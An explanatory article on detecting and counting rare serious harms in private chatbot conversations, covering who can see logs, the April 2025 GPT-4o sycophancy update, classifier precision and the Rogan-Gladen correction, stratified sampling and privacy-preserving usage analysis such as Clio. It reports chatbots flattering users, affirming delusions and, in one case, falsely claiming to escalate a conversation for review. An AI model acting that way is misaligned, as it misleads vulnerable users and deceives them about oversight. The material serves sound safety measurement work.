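# Detecting Rare Serious Harms in Private Chatbot Conversations

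## What the harms are and why they are hard to see

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for anything from recipes and cover letters to advice on their private lives. A few users have come to serious harm after long conversations in which a chatbot affirmed their delusions or responded badly when they wrote about suicide. Nobody has a reliable count of these cases. They make up a tiny share of all conversations and leave no public trace, and the person best placed to report one is often unable to.

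### Who can see a conversation

The company that runs a chatbot holds the conversation logs, and users can reread their own conversations. Everyone else, including parents, doctors and university researchers, can see a conversation only if the company or the user shares it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) contrasts this with social media, where many people can inspect a public post.

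Even the people closest to a user may not know that the conversations exist. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother recalls in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that Rottenberg had not told her parents or her best friend how distressed she was, and that her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had been writing about it to ChatGPT. The family learned this only because the friend, visiting months after the death, asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents chose not to sue, so a court case would not have revealed the log either.

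A company can also hold logs without reading them. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They found that in the spring of 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

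OpenAI has since begun to search for talk of suicide and self-harm, but it might not refer the conversations it finds to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to hurt others and can refer cases to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

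That leaves the user, who may see no harm to report. According to *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, people in a psychotic episode may have difficulty recognising what is real. Distress without psychosis can also make people less sceptical. *The Agony of Opacity*, a 2025 paper on chatbots in mental health support, cites research suggesting that acutely distressed people more readily accept new information as fact and act on it as if it were an instruction, particularly when it seems to come from an authority.

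Micky Small's case shows the change in someone who was sceptical at first. Small was using ChatGPT to work on screenplays in the spring of 2025 when its replies began to describe past lives and claim that she was 42,000 years old. She recalls in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) that she first thought this "absolutely insane". But the replies kept repeating the claims and adding detail, and she began to find them compelling. It took her two months to start finding her way out.

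A user who recognises the harm can still fail to report it to a person. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. NPR (2026) recounts that the exchange led him to believe he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. Nearly a month later, he realised what had happened and tried to report it through the chatbot, which replied that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the transcripts for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), calls these replies false promises.

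### Clinical terms and chatbot terms

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, as reproduced in the medical terminology catalogue CISMeF, defines a delusion as a belief that is demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, that the person holds with conviction, and that contrary evidence does not change, or changes only briefly. Other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept the belief, which excludes articles of religious faith. A chat log is poor evidence for most of these criteria because it records what someone typed, but seldom how firmly they believe it or what the people around them believe. Software can find delusional content in messages, but that is therefore weaker evidence of a delusion than a clinician's finding.

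Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its main symptoms are delusions and hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there, such as voices). Engineers also use "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model produces, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) warns readers not to confuse the two meanings. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and abnormally high energy, in which a person typically sleeps little, talks fast and takes risks they normally wouldn't. It can include delusions, often grandiose ones.

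AI-associated psychosis is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label does not correspond directly to any existing diagnostic category, and that the available accounts mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking.

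NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, defines self-harm broadly in *Terms used in this guideline* as intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever the purpose of the act. By this definition, self-harm need not be a suicide attempt, and thinking about suicide is not in itself self-harm. But statistics about chatbots often group thoughts, plans and acts together.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, because developers tune models on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement well. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did. Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot affirms or elaborates a fixed false belief. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that a delusion builds up over many exchanges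 when sycophancy combines with two other chatbot behaviors, mirroring the user's language and generating highly personal content. They offer this "amplification spiral" as a framework for research, and its hypotheses still need testing.

Chatbot memory is information about a user that the system stores and retrieves in later conversations. Li and colleagues distinguish it from adapting to what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation and from changing the model's parameters, two processes that people easily confuse with memory. Memory can carry over a mistaken assumption as well as a useful preference, so a reviewer who opens a single conversation may be unable to tell where a strange premise came from.

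### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. To refine such a model, OpenAI has it write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

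Before launch, OpenAI tested several candidate versions on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version staff called HH did best: users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. But OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company chose HH based on the user test results. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.

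Complaints started at once. Users posted examples of unearned praise, such as a reply describing a café for soggy cereal as having potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable". In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

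OpenAI caught this problem within days because it affected nearly everyone and people could laugh about it in public. A fault that appeared only in the long, private conversations of a few vulnerable users would not have caused the same outcry. The company's metrics would not have revealed it either, because approval and daily return both rise when a chatbot pleases people, so the behaviour registered as an improvement.

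The withdrawal was also only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic also applied to that version. Brooks's conversation about pi began in May, after the rollback. The dates of the April update therefore do not separate a dangerous period from a safe one.

### From a sign of distress to an injury caused by a reply

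News stories and statistics about chatbots and mental health often run together five different things:

- a sign of distress in a user's message, such as a mention of suicide or an expression of delusional belief;
- a poor reply from the chatbot, for example one that affirms the belief;
- a change in the user's beliefs or plans;
- an injury in the user's life, such as a hospital stay, an act of self-harm or the loss of a job;
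- an injury caused by the reply, meaning one that would not have happened, or would have been milder, had the chatbot responded differently.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Li and colleagues similarly write that, in studies that follow users over time, measures of system behaviour, patterns of use and user outcomes "are not interchangeable".

Distress and delusion need to be measured separately because a person can show either without the other. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two raters with doctoral training in clinical psychology scored simulated user messages for the level of distress and, separately, for the presence of delusional content.

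A reviewer with an agreed standard can judge a chatbot's reply from the text alone, but finding out whether the reply changed someone's mind requires measuring what they believed beforehand. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how manipulatively models behaved and, separately, whether participants' beliefs and behaviour shifted compared with those of a group that had no AI. Logs of real conversations have no such comparison group, and the user's state of mind before the first message is usually unknown.

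Most injuries happen outside the conversation, and their causes are even harder to establish. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot had encouraged the idea and reassured her that she was not crazy. But she had also been losing sleep and taking prescription stimulants, and NIMH lists sleep deprivation and certain prescription medications among the possible causes of psychosis. Becoming ill may also lead someone to use a chatbot for hours a day, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse.

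Research on ordinary users has the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it. Li and colleagues note that the link with heavy use therefore does not show that more use made anyone worse, and that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes.

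An experiment that randomly assigned distressed people to a sycophantic chatbot would show whether it harms them, but no researcher could ethically run it. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) simulated that pairing, using language models as both the distressed person and the chatbot. Its ethics statement warns that the generated transcripts "are not evidence about real people".

### Four invented cases

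None of the people below exist. The table shows what a well-informed observer could establish about each of them.

| Case | Sign of distress | Poor reply | Beliefs or plans changed for the worse | Injury | Injury caused by the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal user, answered well | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Novelist writing a paranoid character | Only in appearance | No | No | No | No |
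| Delusion met with a neutral reply | Yes | Open to dispute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ordinary chats, later hospital stay | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot late at night that she wants to die. The chatbot replies warmly and directly, asks whether she is safe now, gives her a crisis line and urges her to wake her sister, which she does. Any count of users who mention suicide will include her, so anyone who treats that count as a measure of harm will count a success as a harm. People can disagree, though, about what makes a reply good. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, and experts who spoke to NPR doubted that such a suggestion is enough.

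A novelist pastes a chapter outline into a conversation with a chatbot. Forty messages later, the novelist asks for a monologue by a man who is certain that his neighbours have bugged his flat, and the chatbot writes three vivid pages that express no doubt. The monologue is harmless given the outline, but read alone it looks like severe delusion reinforcement, so a detector that scores messages one at a time will raise a false alarm.

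Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues are putting thoughts into his head, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies neutrally that this sounds stressful and suggests noting down when it happens. The reply does not affirm the belief, so a strict reviewer would not call the exchange delusion reinforcement. Another reviewer might object that keeping a diary could strengthen the belief, and that the reply did not point him towards a doctor. If the man comes back every evening with new entries, each answer may pass review even though the conversation as a whole goes badly. Li and colleagues describe this kind of risk with a milder example, a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. They argue that a reviewer has to ask whether the exchange encourages reflection or gradually makes alternatives harder to consider.

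The last case is a student who asks for help with essays and a revision timetable, and a month later enters hospital with mania. No message contains anything alarming. Perhaps the chatbot had no part in it, and the illness caused both the sleeplessness and the long nights of work. Perhaps having help available at any hour made it easier to stay up, or perhaps the conversations that mattered took place on another service. The times of the messages might offer a clue, because disrupted sleep is one of the warning signs of psychosis that NIMH lists. No search of their wording would identify this student, but a psychiatrist who asked about chatbot use might.

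### Messages, conversations, weekly users and patients

Prevalence is the share of a group that shows a feature in a given period. Calculating it requires the size of the whole group (the denominator) as well as the number of cases. Published figures on chatbot harms use at least four units: messages, conversations, weekly users and patients. A rate for one unit cannot be converted into a rate for another without more information.

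A hypothetical service has 1,000 users in a given week, each of whom has 10 conversations of 10 messages, for a total of 10,000 conversations and 100,000 messages. Of those messages, 100 (0.1%) contain delusional content. If one user wrote them all, they appear in 10 conversations (0.1%) and involve 0.1% of users. If 100 users wrote one each, they appear in 100 conversations (1%) and involve 10% of users. Someone who knew only the message rate could therefore misjudge the number of users involved by a factor of 100.

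Real use is much more uneven than this, which makes the problem worse. Brooks's transcripts contain more than a million words. A user like him adds thousands of messages to a message count but only one person to a user count. A random sample of messages is therefore far more likely to include him than an equally large random sample of users, though on a service with hundreds of millions of users, either would probably miss him.

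A rate depends on the period it covers as well as the unit. If 0.1% of users show a feature each week, the yearly figure is 0.1% when they are always the same people and about 5% when they are new people each week. A "user" is also usually an account, and one person can have several.

Converting a rate into a number of people adds no information about harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR applied that rate to 900 million users and arrived at about 1.35 million people a week. That is the number of people who showed a sign of distress, and it would include the woman who woke her sister.

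The patient is the narrowest of the four units. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study whose denominator was 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some of them may never have used a chatbot, and the denominator excludes chatbot users who never sought care there. The excluded group could be large. Only a minority of people who self-harm go to hospital, according to NICE, and psychotic symptoms commonly last more than a year before treatment. A rate among such patients can't usefully be compared with a rate among weekly users, because the two describe different populations.

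Specialists can also confuse the number of people with the number of conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes research by Jared Moore and colleagues as a study of "19 real conversations", but the research covered 4,761 conversations from 19 people.

### Where the evidence comes from

Companies can study conversations in bulk with software that shows staff only totals and group summaries. They can also run classifiers, programs that label text, on conversations as they happen. Users and relatives can describe injuries that never appear in a log. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 such reports, and its survey had separate questions for people writing about someone else. Some people who were harmed have donated their full transcripts to researchers. Health records document illness and sometimes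 mention a chatbot. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its logs during discovery, the stage when each side must produce relevant records.

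## Counting rare events with imperfect detectors

No company can have people read every conversation, so usage analysis and live monitoring both depend on classifiers to pick out the few that matter. When classifiers search for something rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false cases than real ones.

### Precision, recall and specificity

Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier flags (medical papers call it sensitivity). Specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Unlike recall and specificity, it depends directly on how common the cases are.

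Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 100 of them contain delusion reinforcement, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
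| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Using the number of flags as the number of cases would give a count about eleven times too high. Overall accuracy obscures this problem because the detector labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate but miss every case.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula:

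precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 1 conversation in 100 were a case, the same detector's precision would be 90%. Precision measured on a test set full of cases therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, and the same caution applies to accuracy. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for psychological risk factors in chatbot replies, reports 92.4% agreement between its automatic labels and a human rater, but warns that this figure describes a targeted sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless conversations would raise 76,000 false flags for every million of them.

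Developers can raise recall by flagging conversations at a lower score, but this produces more false positives. OpenAI accepts that trade-off in its own detection system, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). False positives usually affect a count of cases more than missed cases do. In the example, missed cases lower the count by 10 and false positives raise it by 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the prevalence at which the two errors cancel out. For this detector it is about 1%, and the raw count is too high for anything rarer.

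Pinterest measures every day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, using language models as raters. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if prevalence is 0.1% and raters wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless items, about half of all flags are false. They tune their prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set minimum. They also check any sudden rise in the measured rate before trusting it, because rater errors tend to inflate the measured rate of rare events.

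Some published rates for chatbots are far lower than 0.1%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to grade replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave to real ChatGPT users. The grader marked 3.7 replies in every 100,000 as disallowed content on self-harm and 5.2 as disallowed content on mental health. The researchers caution that their graders "may be imperfect". If the self-harm grader wrongly flagged 4 in every 100,000 harmless replies, false positives could account for the entire self-harm figure, so that rate is informative only if the grader's specificity is well above 99.996%. OpenAI's forecasts, 5.5 for self-harm and 3.1 for mental health, were within a factor of two of the measured rates. But the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing them would not reveal an error that affected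 both.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had this problem with screening tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the two ways in which an item can end up flagged:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

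prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the share the detector would flag if there were no cases. The denominator is the rate at which the detector flags true cases minus the rate at which it flags harmless items. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula fails, because the flags carry no information.

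In the example, the flagged share is 1,090 in a million, or 0.00109. Adding 0.999 and subtracting 1 leaves 0.00009, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.0001, which is the true prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

The formula recovers the true prevalence only because the analyst's figure for specificity was exactly right. If the analyst believes that specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.89%, the detector flags about 1,100 harmless conversations instead of 1,000, for a total of 1,190 flags, and the formula returns 0.00021. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point has roughly doubled the estimate, from 100 cases to 211. If the true specificity were 99.91%, the detector would raise about 990 flags in all, fewer than the 1,000 false flags the analyst expects, and the corrected prevalence would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction in a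 study of scientific peer reviews, sets such results to zero, but a company following that rule would report no cases in a month that had 100.

Estimating specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would require checking about 380,000 harmless conversations by hand. Even then, the margin of error would be as large as the prevalence.

Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the detector's error rates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected prevalence is:

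[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + P² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)²

Here F is the flagged share of n conversations and P is the corrected prevalence. The analyst measured specificity, S, on m₀ harmless conversations and recall, R, on m₁ true cases. The recall term is multiplied by P², so it almost vanishes when P is tiny. With 10,000 hand-checked harmless conversations and 100 known cases, uncertainty about recall moves the example's estimate by about 7 cases per million either way, while uncertainty about specificity moves it by about 690. An analyst correcting a rare count should therefore spend nearly all the checking effort on harmless conversations.

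A detector's error rates may need to be measured again when the mix of conversations changes. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid after such a change if the detector's errors depend only on whether an item is a true case, but that condition is hard to meet with chatbots. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 5% of fiction-writing conversations, like the novelist's monologue, and 0.05% of other harmless ones. If fiction makes up 1% of harmless conversations, specificity is 99.90%. If a writing competition raises that share to 1.2%, specificity falls to 99.89%, and a count corrected with the old specificity doubles even though there are no new cases.

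Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to grade two other models' exam answers. In biology, the graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong for one model than for the other. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates produced a confident but wrong finding that the more accurate model was less accurate. A company that compares rates of delusion reinforcement before and after an update runs the same risk unless it remeasures its detector's error rates on the new model's replies.

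### Sampling in layers

A company with access to its logs can have clinicians read the flagged conversations instead of relying on the detector's specificity. In the example, the detector flags 1,090 conversations, few enough to read in full. After the clinicians discard the false positives, 90 true cases remain.

When there are too many flags to read, reviewers can estimate precision from a random sample of them. The estimated number of cases is then the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by recall. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, uses a classifier to identify messages that mainly express something, such as a feeling, instead of asking for information or a task. In a hand-labelled sample, its recall was 0.78 and its precision 0.35, so it assigned about 2.2 times as many conversations to that category as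 belonged there. The paper treats the resulting prevalence as a "noisy upper bound".

Analysts have to read some unflagged conversations to find the cases that the detector missed, but choosing them at random is inefficient. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 conversations contains half a case on average. Stratified sampling instead uses the score that most detectors produce alongside a yes or no. The analyst sorts conversations into layers by score, reads all of the top layer and smaller shares of the lower ones, and weights each case by the number of conversations it represents.

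| Layer | Conversations | Read | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 1,090 | 90 | 90 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 910 | 455 | 2 | 4 |
| Unflagged, all others | 998,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The readers saw half of the middle layer, so each case they found there counts as two. They read about 1 in 200 conversations in the bottom layer, so a single case there would have counted as 200 and raised the total from 94 to 294.

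Pinterest's system works on the same principle without fixed layers. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimate then divides by that chance, so items the system was likely to pick count for less. Dobi and colleagues report that this gave samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Because the risk score only decides which items to examine, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation, severely degrading the score widened the confidence interval by 63% and left the average estimate almost unchanged. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the plain score.

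Oversampling and reweighting can also estimate how often a model will give a rare reply to a particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, samples replies from the altered model, and reweights them to reflect how likely the original model was to produce them.

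In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each prompt in a large set draws out an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they observe rises predictably as they add prompts, which lets them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Neither method can count people in distress, because testing a model doesn't show how often users send such prompts or who sends them.

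### Missed cases and the rule of three

Even if a random sample of 5,000 conversations contains no cases, the other 993,000 in the layer may contain some. If a share p of the layer were cases, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen conversations would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So when a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

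For the bottom layer, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. That layer has 998,000 conversations, so it could contain up to about 600 missed cases, more than six times the 94 in the other two layers. In the invented example it contains only 6, but the readers can't know that. To lower the limit to 10 missed cases, they would have to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a single case.

The same gap in knowledge makes recall very hard to measure, because recall is the share of all cases, including missed ones, that the detector found. If the bottom layer contains no cases, the detector found 90 of 94, a recall of 96%. If it contains 600, recall is 13%. A developer can instead test the detector on known cases, such as transcripts from lawsuits or conversations that users reported. But someone had already noticed those cases, and unnoticed ones may look quite different. If the known cases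 came from the detector's own flags, measured recall would be 100% however many cases it had missed.

Slingshot AI audited its own mental health chatbot, Ash, for conversations about suicide or self-harm in which the user had received no crisis resources. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit, which used a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to research use. A language model judged each conversation four times, and clinicians read the flagged conversations that Ash's safety classifier had missed. They found three failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent.

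Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random from all 20,000, flagged or not, without seeing the software's labels. Six concerned suicide or self-harm. The language model had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. Recall in this sample was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%. That would be 100 failures in the 20,000, whereas the clinicians found three.

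Stamatis and colleagues also give a narrower range of 3 to 5.5 failures by dividing the three failures by the highest and lowest plausible values of recall. This assumes that the language model detects Ash's failures as reliably as it detects conversations that Ash handled well. The six cases can't be used to test this assumption, because Ash handled all of them well. If a user's wording is too indirect for Ash to notice, the language model might miss it too.

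The language model also flagged 5 of the 594 harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.2%. About half of its flags were correct because 1% of the sampled conversations concerned suicide or self-harm. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same specificity would produce about 8,400 false flags per million conversations, and about 1% of all flags would be correct.

Recall can be low even when conversations are short and mundane. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had people read every test conversation in several batches from a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the readers identified nine recurring problems, and an automatic check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, although readers confirmed 23 defects. It did worst on problems that can be seen only by comparing several messages. For example,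 one customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling a cart and then asked to confirm the order.

The fault lay partly in how the company had connected its software, because a language model's notes often mentioned the problem but the pass-or-fail check didn't use them. Still, the difficulty with problems that span multiple messages is relevant to delusion reinforcement, which may build up over hundreds of messages. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help when a check flags nothing, because a flagged share of zero provides no information about the true rate.

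Researchers can also use the rule of three to work out how large a sample they need. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, regenerated the final reply in about 100,000 public conversations. They note that a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including a behaviour at least once only if the behaviour occurs in about 0.003% of replies or more. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss it, but it could still happen many times a week on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

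### When raters disagree

All these calculations treat the human reader's label as correct, but trained readers often disagree. Suppose two clinicians independently read the same 1,000 conversations and mark those in which the chatbot reinforces a delusion.

| | Clinician B: case | Clinician B: not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: case | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clinician A: not a case | 10 | 970 | 980 |
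| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%. But each of them marks only 2% as cases, so they would agree often even if they marked conversations at random. The chance that both would say "case" is 0.02 × 0.02, and the chance that both would say "not a case" is 0.98 × 0.98, which together come to 96.08%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

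kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians had each marked half of the conversations as cases and still agreed on 98%, kappa would be 0.96. A percentage of agreement therefore means little without knowing how common cases were in the sample.

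The disagreement alone changes the prevalence estimate by a factor of three, from 10 cases when counting only the conversations that both clinicians marked to 30 when counting those that either marked. It also limits how well a detector can be measured. Judged against clinician A, clinician B has a recall of 50% and a specificity of 99.0%. A claim that a detector's specificity is 99.9% makes sense only with a standard that experts can apply more consistently than these two did. A written definition and a third reader to resolve disputes can help, though what counts as a case then becomes partly a matter of convention.

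A rater with a high kappa can still make errors that distort a study's conclusions, because kappa does not measure how the errors are distributed. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments that did not contain the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so the model's labels showed toxicity rising as threads went on, while the human labels showed it falling slightly. The standard correction for error rates made the false trend more than twice as steep. Yue and Vance prove that even a rater with a kappa of 0.9 could produce labels showing any trend from a steep fall to a steep rise.

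They found this bias in comments, not in conversations with chatbots, but a study of whether delusion reinforcement grows as conversations get longer would be open to the same kind of mistake if its classifier raised more false alarms on long conversations than on short ones. To correct the bias, they let the language model choose, with known probabilities, which comments people should label, and then use those labels to adjust the model's predictions. In their data, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false trend.

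## Usage analysis that hides individual conversations

Most of the checks described so far require people to read conversations that users may regard as private. Privacy-preserving usage analysis avoids nearly all of that reading by showing people only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. Several companies now have such a system, and Anthropic's is the best documented. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works and reports tests of it. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

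### From conversations to group descriptions

Clio starts with a random sample, which analysts can draw by conversation or by chatbot reply. Sampling by conversation gives long and short conversations the same chance of selection. If analysts instead pick replies at random and take the conversation around each one, a conversation with 200 replies is about 200 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Delusional conversations often run long, so they would make up a larger share of a sample drawn by reply.

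Clio then extracts features from each conversation. Some are counts, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model answers a question about the conversation in a sentence or two. One standard question is what the user's overall request was. The model is told to leave out names, places and other identifying details.

To group similar conversations, another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centre points among these lists and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because knowing it could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

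Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads 50 answers from inside the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model rates each description for identifying detail, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any group whose description fails. Analysts can then browse the groups that are left, from broad categories to narrow ones.

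In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The judge in this test, also a language model, had been right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions were accurate. They generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. For artificial conversations about harmful topics, the figure was 84%. When people compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests.

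An accurate summary can still omit the harm. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to find messages he believes a radio station has hidden for him in its playlists, and the chatbot lists some. If an analyst has a model summarize only the user's overall request, the summary might be that he wanted help interpreting song lyrics, which leaves out the chatbot's affirmation of his belief. To find delusion reinforcement, the analyst has to ask the model how the chatbot responded to implausible claims.

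### Why rare harms disappear

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". One reason is that Clio discards groups below a minimum size. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations from 20 accounts, and a sample of a million conversations contains 100 cases of delusion reinforcement. If 30 of them closely resemble one another, they may form their own group, which Clio discards as too small. If one man wrote 60 similar conversations, his group has enough conversations but only one account. Clio rightly discards that group too, because a description of it would describe him.

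Large groups can also hide cases. Clio sorts conversations by subject, so those involving delusions may be scattered across groups about physics, neighbours or dead relatives. Five cases that involve physics might be grouped with 195 ordinary physics questions. The model that names the group has instructions to describe most of the conversations in it, not just one or two, so the analyst would see a title like "Explain concepts in physics".

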